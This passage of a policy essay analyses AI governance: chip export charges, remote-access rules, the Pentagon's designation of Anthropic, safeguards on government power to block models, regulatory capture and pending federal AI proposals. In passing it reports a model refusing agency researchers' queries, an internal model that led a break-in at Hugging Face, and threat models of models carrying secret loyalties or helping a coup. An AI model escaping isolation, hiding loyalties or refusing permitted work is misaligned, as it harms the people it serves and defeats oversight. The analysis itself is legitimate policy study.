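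In August 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China if the company gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he extended the idea to the more powerful H200, at 25 per cent. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes him saying of the first deal that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something".

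A charge on chip sales leaves the chips just as capable. It could reduce the danger indirectly, by making buyers order fewer chips or by paying for inspectors to catch smugglers. But Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, expects that Chinese companies would almost certainly accept the extra cost, and the proclamation that later imposed the 25 per cent charge does not reserve the money for enforcement.

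The payment also gives the government a reason to approve doubtful sales, because the government collects more when Nvidia sells more. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026. A 25 per cent charge on sales of that size would raise $600 million. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, warned in 2025 that such a deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee", quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

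Congress had already banned fees for export licence applications in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a letter to the administration, House members added that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). An official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not mention the required payment.

The government put the H200 arrangement in writing in two documents in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse these sales and introduced case-by-case review. It also required an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States before they went to China. A day earlier, Trump had signed the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative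 Products*, which put a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so the testing requirement meant that chips bound for China had to enter the United States first, where they were subject to the duty.

The main conditions differ in how much they have to do with security.

| Condition | How it could reduce the danger | Who else gains |
|---|---|---|
| China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do | It limits the computing power that reaches China | American chip buyers |
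| The Chinese buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists remote users | It makes it harder for banned users to reach the chips | Nobody obvious |
| An independent American laboratory tests the chips | It confirms that they are no more powerful than the licence allows | The US Treasury, which collects duty when they arrive |
| Exports may not delay American orders | It may help the United States stay ahead | American chip buyers |
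| The importer pays a 25 per cent duty | It may slightly reduce demand | The US Treasury |

Trump based the duty on a law about imports that threaten national security, saying that the country depended too heavily on foreign chips. But he exempted chips for American data centres, startups, research, consumer products and public agencies. Dong argues that in practice the duty falls only on chips going to China, which makes it in effect an illegal licence fee. According to the proclamation, the exemptions help build an American supply chain, and broader tariffs may follow. This explains the exemptions, but not how taxing chips bound for China would make the United States less dependent on imports.

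The case for allowing the sales is separate from the case for the charge. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said that selling H200s under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Someone could accept that argument and still oppose the charge, or think the sales too dangerous however much the government charges.

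The arrangement leaves officials a lot of freedom. They judge each application individually, and the 2018 act let the bureau issue its rule without first inviting public comment. Dong notes that the act also rules out the usual court review, though she thinks a court could still enforce the explicit ban on fees. The duty has no end date, but the Commerce Secretary must tell the president if the duty no longer seems necessary.

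Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November, without explaining why, that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing had also been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express.

### Renting chips abroad

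Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November. Unlike the revenue share, the rule blocks a way around the controls. It also extends American authority to foreign data centres that use the chips.

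National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. That equals about 570 chips at the performance limit in the January rule. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model alone. But a low threshold makes it harder to split a large project among several data centres, and even a modest number of chips can run a dangerous model that someone else has trained.

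Officials can extend the requirement by telling a company that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Someone can therefore think the rule closes a dangerous gap and still object that officials took a power they had been asking Congress to grant.

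### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that this let the government bar both its own agencies and its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

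Hegseth relied on two statutes, a defence procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic (2026) challenged the designation under each statute in a different court, and the results conflicted.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the designation under the defence procurement law |
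| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refused to pause the FASCSA designation |
| August | District court in California | Ruled that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one |

The courts disagreed less about Anthropic's conduct than the results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court read the defence procurement law as requiring a bad motive on the supplier's part and found that Anthropic had none. The D.C. Circuit disputed neither point, but its majority held that FASCSA required only a reasonable judgement that the supplier posed a risk. The dissenting judge thought it also required malicious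 intent.

The majority found Hegseth's judgement reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

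The Pentagon had a real concern, since an army needs to know whether its software will work. But it could have avoided much of the danger by using another model for military operations. Excluding Claude from contractors' work makes sense mainly where that work feeds into an operation. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon had earlier told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems and deliverables, which is narrower than a ban on every use.

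The timing also looks bad for the government, because Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding. In October, 17 former national security officials urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider and called "conclusion first and justification later" the "hallmark of pretext", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. That is surprising if Anthropic's products are a security risk, though a model could be good at finding software flaws and still be unsuitable for combat. An official can also announce a sound decision before finishing the paperwork, so the timing is better evidence about how the decision was made than about whether the products are dangerous.

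Anthropic could appeal, but the D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favor because national security was at stake. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges had questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court took more than six months to rule on a designation it had acknowledged would likely cause Anthropic some irreparable harm. On 18 November the administration asked the full court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

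The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would help anyone trying to seize power. The former officials argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if the Pentagon may blacklist companies over any safeguard it dislikes. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that nobody elected Anthropic, and that Congress and the courts should decide how the military may use AI. That argument is strong where the law sets clear limits, but weaker where Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible, because "all lawful purposes" then includes uses that lawmakers have not thought to forbid.

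### A power to block a model

A government agency with the power to block a model could have an even greater effect on a developer than the Pentagon's designation. Unlike the voluntary White House Accord, Amodei's November outline would give the government this power. The outline is based on five principles. Under the first three, developers would assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The other two are a slower pace for the most advanced AI and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human help.

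A law could confine such a power to catastrophic risk by making an agency follow these steps:

1. An evaluator finds that a model or training run has crossed a published danger level, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen.
2. The agency issues a written finding that names the possible catastrophe, the route to it and the missing safeguard. It puts dangerous technical details in a secret annex that a judge can read.
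3. The agency blocks that model or training run and leaves the developer's other products alone.
4. The developer can appeal at once to a court that has technical advisers and must rule within, say, 30 days. The block stays in force until then.
5. The block ends when the developer fixes the problem, or after 90 days unless the agency proves that the danger remains.
6. The agency may not consider the model's political opinions or the developer's other disputes with the government, accept payment for approval, or use the test data for anything else.

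The last step rules out the main abuses that critics see in the Chinese, chip and Pentagon cases. The deadline for a ruling matters because AI models go out of date quickly. If an appeal took six months, as Anthropic's did, an unjustified block could ruin a model's commercial value before the court lifted it.

Under these limits, an agency that needs strong proof may act too late, because evidence about a new danger is often incomplete. This is especially likely if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. The law could let the agency block a model briefly on a reasonable suspicion and require better evidence for each extension.

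Limits on the speed of AI progress would be harder to confine. The hazard is how fast the whole field advances, so officials would need a measure of progress that developers could not easily manipulate. Without one, the decision would depend largely on officials' opinion of how fast is too fast. Congress could reduce that discretion by limiting something easier to observe, such as the computing power a company devotes to automated AI research, although this would also restrict some harmless research.

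### When control becomes the danger

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how concentrated control of the most capable models could make a coup easier. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and workers, and have often failed when enough of them refused. If AI systems could do that work, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

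Davidson and his co-authors identify three main dangers. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that its users cannot detect, and the model might pass it on when it helps to build its successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI capabilities such as military strategy, weapons design or hacking. This argument is about what future systems might do, and nobody has yet staged a coup in any of these ways.

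Because of the third danger, blocking a training run differs from blocking a release. If the government stops a model's training, nobody gets the finished model. If it stops only the release, the developer still has the model, and officials may be able to use it while the public, the courts and the political opposition cannot. A law that limits public access to a model should therefore limit the government's access too. It could let the legislature and independent evaluators inspect how officials use the model, and prevent any one person from commanding it. The Forethought paper recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several bodies, checking models for secret loyalties and making AI systems refuse to help with a coup.

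Supporters of strong regulation can reply that no rule is enforceable without a capable state, because someone has to inspect data centres, check test results and punish companies that lie. A weak government doesn't guarantee safety from a coup either, since the head of an AI company could also seize power, and only a capable government could stop him.

In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a state's ability to carry out its decisions from its rulers' freedom to act without consulting anyone else. This distinction helps to reconcile the two arguments. An AI agency could have 500 expert inspectors and very little freedom over when to block a model, or five inspectors and complete freedom. The larger agency would be better at preventing catastrophes and harder to abuse. But it would also be more dangerous if a later government removed its limits, so the courts and legislature need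 to be strong enough to defend those limits.

### The vulnerable world

This reconciliation fails if the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

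Bostrom gives the example of a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from a battery, some metal and glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people. Governments could not ban such common materials, and punishing people afterwards would be too late. He argues that a black ball would probably bring devastation as long as states have a limited ability to stop crimes in advance, the world has a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. An AI system that let any novice make a pandemic virus could be a black ball.

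Bostrom considers an extreme remedy he calls a high-tech panopticon. Everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would watch for signs of a forbidden weapon, and officials would review suspicious recordings and send help if necessary. He warns that a government could use the system to make tyranny permanent, and that preparing it creates a risk even if nobody means to switch it on. He does not claim that the world is certainly vulnerable or that anyone should build the system now.

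The panopticon does badly on nearly all six features. Officials would have to interpret ambiguous behaviour, and would record everything people did in order to find a tiny number of attackers. They might have to keep the warning signs secret so that attackers could not avoid them. People could appeal only after officials had acted. The power could hardly expire, because people would not forget how to make the weapon. And recordings of everyone's life would be useful for almost any other purpose, including finding political opponents.

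Yet the panopticon might pass the pathway test, because it could stop an attacker before the attack. The case for it still fails if a less intrusive measure would work as well, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, controlling access to the most dangerous models or improving vaccines. Bostrom's argument is hardest to answer if no such measure exists.

Suppose, with invented figures, that universal surveillance cuts the chance of a civilisation-ending attack this century from 10 to 2 per cent but raises the chance of a permanent tyranny from 1 to 6 per cent. If both outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is worth having, because it removes 8 percentage points of risk and adds 5. If the tyranny is twice as bad as the attack, the added 5 points count as 10 and surveillance does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but even two people who agreed on them and on all six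 features could reach opposite conclusions if they disagreed about which outcome is worse.

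## Where do these tests give the wrong answer?

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission enforcing it was useful because it satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to take the railways' side more often as it grew older. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that industry captured even the first national regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter shows only what one interested lawyer predicted and contains no direct evidence that the commission did what he expected.

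A leaked email about an AI bill could mislead people in the same way. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The quarrel justifies questioning the son but not convicting him.

### What proof of capture requires

In his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter argues that most studies of capture show only that a decision matched an industry's wishes. A match can also occur because officials were representing voters, or because the industry and the public wanted the same thing. Under his and Moss's definition, a critic must show that policy moved from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry was responsible. In their introduction to the book, Carpenter and Moss say the critic's account of the public interest must be specific enough that someone else could disprove it. They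 also say the industry must have intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The economist Roger Noll pointed out that all regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

Carpenter and Moss admit their standard for regulatory capture may miss real cases, since it requires proof of intent. They accept this because they think people allege capture far too often. Someone worried about catastrophe might risk a few false accusations to catch more real cases, but should then call any claim made without that proof a suspicion.

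Even proven capture may not justify repealing a rule. Moss and Carpenter explain why in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Let *B* be a rule's benefits, *K* its costs and *C* the value lost to capture. If any net benefit makes a rule worth having, the public should keep it as long as *B* − *K* − *C* is above zero. A rule with benefits of 10 and costs of 4 is therefore worth keeping as long as the loss from capture is less than 6. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak below that point and strong above it, and they suspect that strong capture is rare. If companies have weakened a reporting duty that still does some good, the remedy is to repair it.

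### Two familiar stories

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which licensed American radio stations, refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. The economist Thomas Hazlett later presented this as a classic case of capture, in which existing stations kept frequencies scarce to shut out competitors. Scarcity did protect those stations, so his explanation seems plausible if you ask only who gained.

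In *Capturing History* (2014), Jonathan Decker and David Moss went back to the historical record. Wallach, who reviewed their work, notes that Hazlett had relied heavily on one magazine. Engineers had feared that new channels would cause interference, and amateurs did not want to lose more of the spectrum to commercial stations. Manufacturers worried that listeners' sets would become obsolete because they could not receive the new wavelengths. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. With so many groups already opposed to expansion, the commission hardly needed secret pressure to reject it. Moss and Carpenter call the evidence of capture "essentially zero", but this does not independently confirm *Capturing History*, because Moss helped to write both assessments.

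The second story is about the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The spill was more than ten times the size of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. In *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, Honigsberg (2011) blames a 1982 merger that made the agency responsible for both regulating drilling and collecting revenue from it. He writes that the agency issued permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions, and let companies draft rules that suited them. Investigators also documented bribery and excessive gifts.

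Christopher Carrigan accepts that the misconduct happened but doubts that it explains the agency's priorities. In his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, as Wallach summarises it, he finds broad public support for producing more energy. When the agency rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to drilling, it was carrying out its mandate. Voters and legislators had given it aims that could conflict, and the bribes don't show that it would otherwise have put safety first.

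Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, argues that when an agency consistently adopts the safety policies industry proposes, observers should presume capture and the agency should have to disprove it, because the pattern suggests the agency is not taking precautions on the public's behalf. He also says that conservative interests have spent billions of dollars to influence public opinion about government. If some of that money increased support for drilling, public support is a weaker defence of the agency than Carrigan suggests.

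The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Honest officials were what the agency needed if the cause was bribery, but they would have made many of the same decisions if the cause was its mandate. Under either explanation, the agency put too little weight on safety, and an observer can establish that without deciding whether the industry had captured it.

### Good arguments and undue influence

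Suppose an AI company asks an agency for 20 changes to a draft rule and gets 15. The company might have succeeded because its engineers understood the technology better than the officials did, or because the officials hoped the company would hire them. If both explanations make 15 changes equally likely, the count isn't evidence for one over the other.

Lobbying is easier to observe than influence. The law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that measuring influence requires estimating what officials would have done without the lobbying. Some scholars have extended the idea of capture to cases in which an industry gets regulators to share its way of thinking. Engstrom replies in *Corralling Capture* that capture in this sense begins to resemble the marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win and others lose.

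Complex subjects make the problem worse. In a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, described by Moss and Carpenter, officials need specialised information that only the industry has. Their decisions can appear to favour the industry even when the officials are pursuing the public interest. Relying on the industry may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

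The reasons for a change are more informative than the number of changes. By the time California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, a legislative committee had described AI auditing as a nascent industry. A critic could check that by counting the firms able to do such an audit in 2025. If there were plenty, the argument was weak and pressure becomes a more likely explanation. A critic can also check whether the agency accepted equally good arguments from people with no financial stake in the decision.

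### When people disagree about the danger

Two honest people can agree on everything a law does but disagree on whether it is worth having. Suppose a hypothetical law costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe without the law | Expected damage the law prevents each year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | The law saves twice what it costs |
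| 1 in 200 | $500 million | The law breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | The law costs 50 times what it saves |

Someone who believes the bottom row may think that only a company's private interest could explain such a wasteful law. Someone who believes the top row may suspect that private interest is behind any attempt to weaken it. The Regulatory Review describes a similar split in American politics, where people on the left see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, and people on the right see it in strict laws that burden small businesses and new competitors.

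The figures don't justify either suspicion. Even in the bottom row, the law reduces catastrophic risk, so it is not a pretext, although it is a very bad bargain. It would help if both sides said how likely they think a catastrophe is before they accuse anyone. They might find that their disagreement is about biology or computer security rather than the bill.

### Quiet years prove little

Nobody can settle the disagreement by waiting to see whether the law works. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and a useful law would halve it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95 per cent with a useful law and 90 per cent with a useless one. After ten such years, someone who was initially 50 per cent confident that the law was useful should be only 51 per cent confident.

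A catastrophe would also be much weaker evidence against the law than the public would probably think. It is about twice as likely in those ten years if the law is useless, so it would raise the probability that the law is useless from 50 to about 66 per cent. The Regulatory Review observes that people often infer capture from a disaster, though laziness, shortsightedness or incompetence can also produce bad policy.

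Near misses can also mislead, although they happen more often than catastrophes and so provide more evidence. If a state receives 5 incident reports one year and 40 the next, AI systems may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become more honest. One way to tell is to check how many of the incidents that became public by another route, such as an announcement by the victim, the developer had also reported to the state. If that share rises from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10, the reporting duty is working better, regardless of the total number of reports.

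### Should reformers accept a weak first law?

A law that does little may still lead to a better one. Salib, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, made this case in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (June 2025), when New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but the governor had not yet signed it. The bill required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. Violations could cost $10 million to $30 million.

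Salib was answering three writers, including Dean Ball, who took the danger seriously but opposed this kind of state law. By his summary, they objected that the wording was vague, that states lacked the resources to enforce such laws, and that a single federal system would be better. He replied that all laws contain some vague words and all regulators have limited budgets. He thought waiting for a federal law made sense only if the critics could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to pass it, and he thought they had neither a better proposal nor a reason to expect one from Congress. No state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with others, and Congress could still override state laws if they became a problem.

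The opposing worry is that a weak law will replace a strong one. Legislators may move on to other subjects, and companies can say the problem has been dealt with. Brennan, Kak and Myers West feared that a mild federal law would also prevent states from going further.

Both sides can cite later events. Salib had suggested that other states might copy a well-drafted law, and California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws. Illinois also added yearly audits. But New York dropped outside audits and cut its fines before its law took effect.

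Whether to accept a weak law depends mainly on whether passing it makes a stronger one less likely. Suppose the weak law would cut the risk by 10 per cent and the strong one by 40 per cent. If the weak law rules out the strong one, reformers should refuse it only if they think the strong one has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. If the weak law has no effect on that chance, they gain nothing by refusing it. Delay also matters, because a strong law that takes four years to pass does not reduce the risk during those years.

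### A sound law, badly enforced

The offshore drilling regulations protected the Gulf less than their text suggested, because the Minerals Management Service so often exempted companies from them. Engstrom worries more about capture in individual decisions like these than in general rulemaking. American agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and invite comments, but a decision not to pursue a company attracts much less notice, and courts generally will not review it. Until Engstrom compiled a large dataset of fraud suits brought by private citizens on the government's behalf, even Congress had no overall view of how the Justice Department decided which ones to join.

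Enforcement can also change without any change to the law's text. Research on mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that enforcement depended partly on political leadership and public attention to accidents. An AI law could therefore protect people well under one governor and badly under the next. An observer should look for published figures on inspections, waivers and cases the agency chose not to pursue, and revisit an earlier verdict after a change of government. Even frequent inspections may cover only paperwork that has little to do with how the company behaves.

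### Scoring a law by its words

Software can now compare hundreds of AI policies, but it works from their text. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores a document on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They chose 91 policies as models and interviewed 24 experts, whose comments helped them revise the scoring criteria. The tool works in four steps:

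1. It cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words.
2. A language model converts each passage, and each of 31 scoring criteria, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. For each criterion, the tool keeps the score of the passage that matches it best.
4. It combines these scores using weights that the researchers chose. Testing, for example, counts for 25 per cent of the safety score and protection for whistleblowers for 10 per cent.

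Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest in the subject the researchers had filed them under. The researchers also ran the tool on 883 other documents and found similar patterns.

Carvão and colleagues then gave the same criteria to six commercial language models, all of which now have newer versions. These models tended to focus on a document's most obvious theme. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the researchers' tool gave it about 50 and 39. The researchers say their tool picked up secondary themes that the commercial models missed, but they tried only one prompt and do not claim that their tool is better in general.

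The tool's scores may be so even partly because of a flaw in its method. It gave the AI provisions of an American defence bill 49 for antitrust, almost the same score as it gave the competition law. DeepSeek's model gave those provisions zero, which seems closer to the truth. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their method can squeeze scores into a narrow range, so small differences between two bills may mean little.

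More importantly, the tool measures how closely a law's words match a subject, and cannot distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it or exempt companies from it. A bill like Illinois's SB 3444, which described safety tests at length and protected developers from lawsuits, might score well on safety. Carvão and colleagues say they measure emphasis, not effect. Several of their experts warned that a policy's effect also depends on funding and enforcement, and one wanted to add enforcement to every set of criteria.

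### Learning the checklist

Drafters can learn from any published test what to put in a bill. The tool keeps only the best-matching passage for each criterion, so adding one paragraph about whistleblowers could raise a bill's score even if the rest of the bill did nothing for them. People who use a checklist can make the same mistake with a bill that provides for an independent auditor but lets an industry committee decide what the auditor examines, or one that sets an expiry date but renews automatically unless the legislature objects.

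Checklists can also underrate bills written by sincere amateurs. A legislator with a small staff may forget to include a way to appeal, while a company's lawyers will know that critics look for one. The company's bill will then look more careful even if it does less to prevent a catastrophe.

Specific cases are harder for a bill's drafters to prepare for. An observer can check the bill's text against a real incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, to see who would have had to act and by when. Drafters can write a bill to handle the best-known incident, so it is better to try several, including some invented ones. If the text doesn't say what would happen in one of these cases, the bill's supporters should be able to explain.

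### Counting one fact three times

Several warning signs can look like strong evidence even when they all come from the same fact. Suppose a bill exempts AI models hosted by domestic cloud companies. The largest of these companies supports the bill, and its foreign rivals oppose it. Suppose each of these three signs, on its own, is three times as likely with a bill that uses safety as a pretext as with a useful one.

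The signs are not independent, so an observer cannot multiply their likelihood ratios to get 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Companies usually support an exemption that helps them, whether or not there is a good safety reason for it, and their rivals usually object. Once the exemption is in the bill, the cloud company might support it in 90 per cent of pretextual cases and 85 per cent of useful ones, which gives its support a ratio of only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. The same figures could apply to the rivals' opposition.

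| Warning sign | Ratio if the signs are independent | Ratio if the exemption explains the other two |
|---|---|---|
| The bill exempts domestic cloud companies | 3 | 3 |
| The largest cloud company supports it | 3 | 1.06 |
| Foreign rivals oppose it | 3 | 1.06 |
| All three together | 27 | About 3.4 |
| Probability that the bill is pretextual, starting from 50 per cent | 96 per cent | 77 per cent |

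An observer who multiplied the three ratios would be almost certain that the bill was a pretext, although the evidence justified only a fairly strong suspicion. To avoid this, the observer can ask how surprising each new sign would be to someone who already knew about the others.

Scoring systems can also count one fact twice. Carvão and colleagues include cybersecurity in both their safety criteria and their national security criteria, so a single passage can raise both scores. The 20 policies they had chosen as models of safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). They regard this overlap as informative because many laws serve both aims, but anyone who added the two scores would credit a law twice for the same provision.

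Reassuring signs can overlap in the same way. A bill might require a yearly audit, a public safety report and a board committee to oversee both. If the report and the committee rely entirely on an auditor the company chooses, a lenient auditor could make all three worthless.

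## What do the tests say about the proposals before the US Congress?

Only one of the four most prominent federal proposals on catastrophic AI risk in December 2026 was a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in both houses of Congress in September. Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's proposals were outlines that the companies had published. The fourth, a duty of care for AI developers, was a draft that senators were negotiating, and the public knew about it only through unnamed aides and lobbyists.

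A gap in an outline means less than a gap in a bill. If a bill lets officials block a model but does not mention appeals, courts may have to deal with the omission, whereas an outline may leave out appeals only because it is short. When applied to an outline, the tests mostly show what its drafters still have to decide.

None of the four proposals is close to becoming law. In October, Hashim and Irwin expected nothing to pass this year (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026), and unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. But President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI (Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes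 two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### What each proposal would do

Amodei's first principle would make companies assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or release it. Under the second, public bodies or licensed private ones would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report. The government could block models it judged unsafe (Common Dreams, 2026). The third would embed evaluators in the companies. The fourth would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve its successors. The fifth would let the authorities stop the training or use of extremely capable models that fall short of safety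 standards.

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which AI Central summarised as testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The post does not propose a number, an enforcer or a law. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot.

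The Senate draft comes from talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products.

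A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place, and then require federal approval before advanced systems could be deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

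| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's proposals | Senate duty of care | Sanders and Casar's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Outline | Outline | Draft under negotiation | Bill |
| Risk pathway | Biological and cyber attack, loss of control, self-improving AI | AI that people cannot understand or control | "Catastrophic risks", such as help with biological or nuclear weapons | AI able to disempower humanity or overthrow the government |
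| Stage covered | Training, internal use and release | Progress past each capability threshold | Design and release | Development and deployment |
| Who is bound | Frontier AI companies | Frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced models | Every person or entity |
| Checks removed | None intended in most areas | Not specified in the November post | State laws on certain AI risks | Not specified in the sponsors' summary |
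| Verifier | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Independent auditors in the September call; not specified in November | Government auditors | The new department |
| State discretion | Block models and extend the wait | Not specified in the November post | Demand proof, and perhaps block models subject to court challenge | Review models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligence |
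| Expiry or review | Each wait lasts 60 to 90 days unless extended | Limits rise over time, with no dates | Not specified | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until the department has rules |

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of all four proposals because the model that led it was never meant for release. Amodei's first principle would have applied, since it covers internal use. The ban would also have applied, since the department would monitor models at every stage. The Senate draft might not have, because its duties reportedly concern products and releases, and an internal research model may be neither. OpenAI's November limits would have applied only if the model had crossed a threshold, though the audits OpenAI requested in September might have found the faulty isolation.

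### A speed limit on self-improvement

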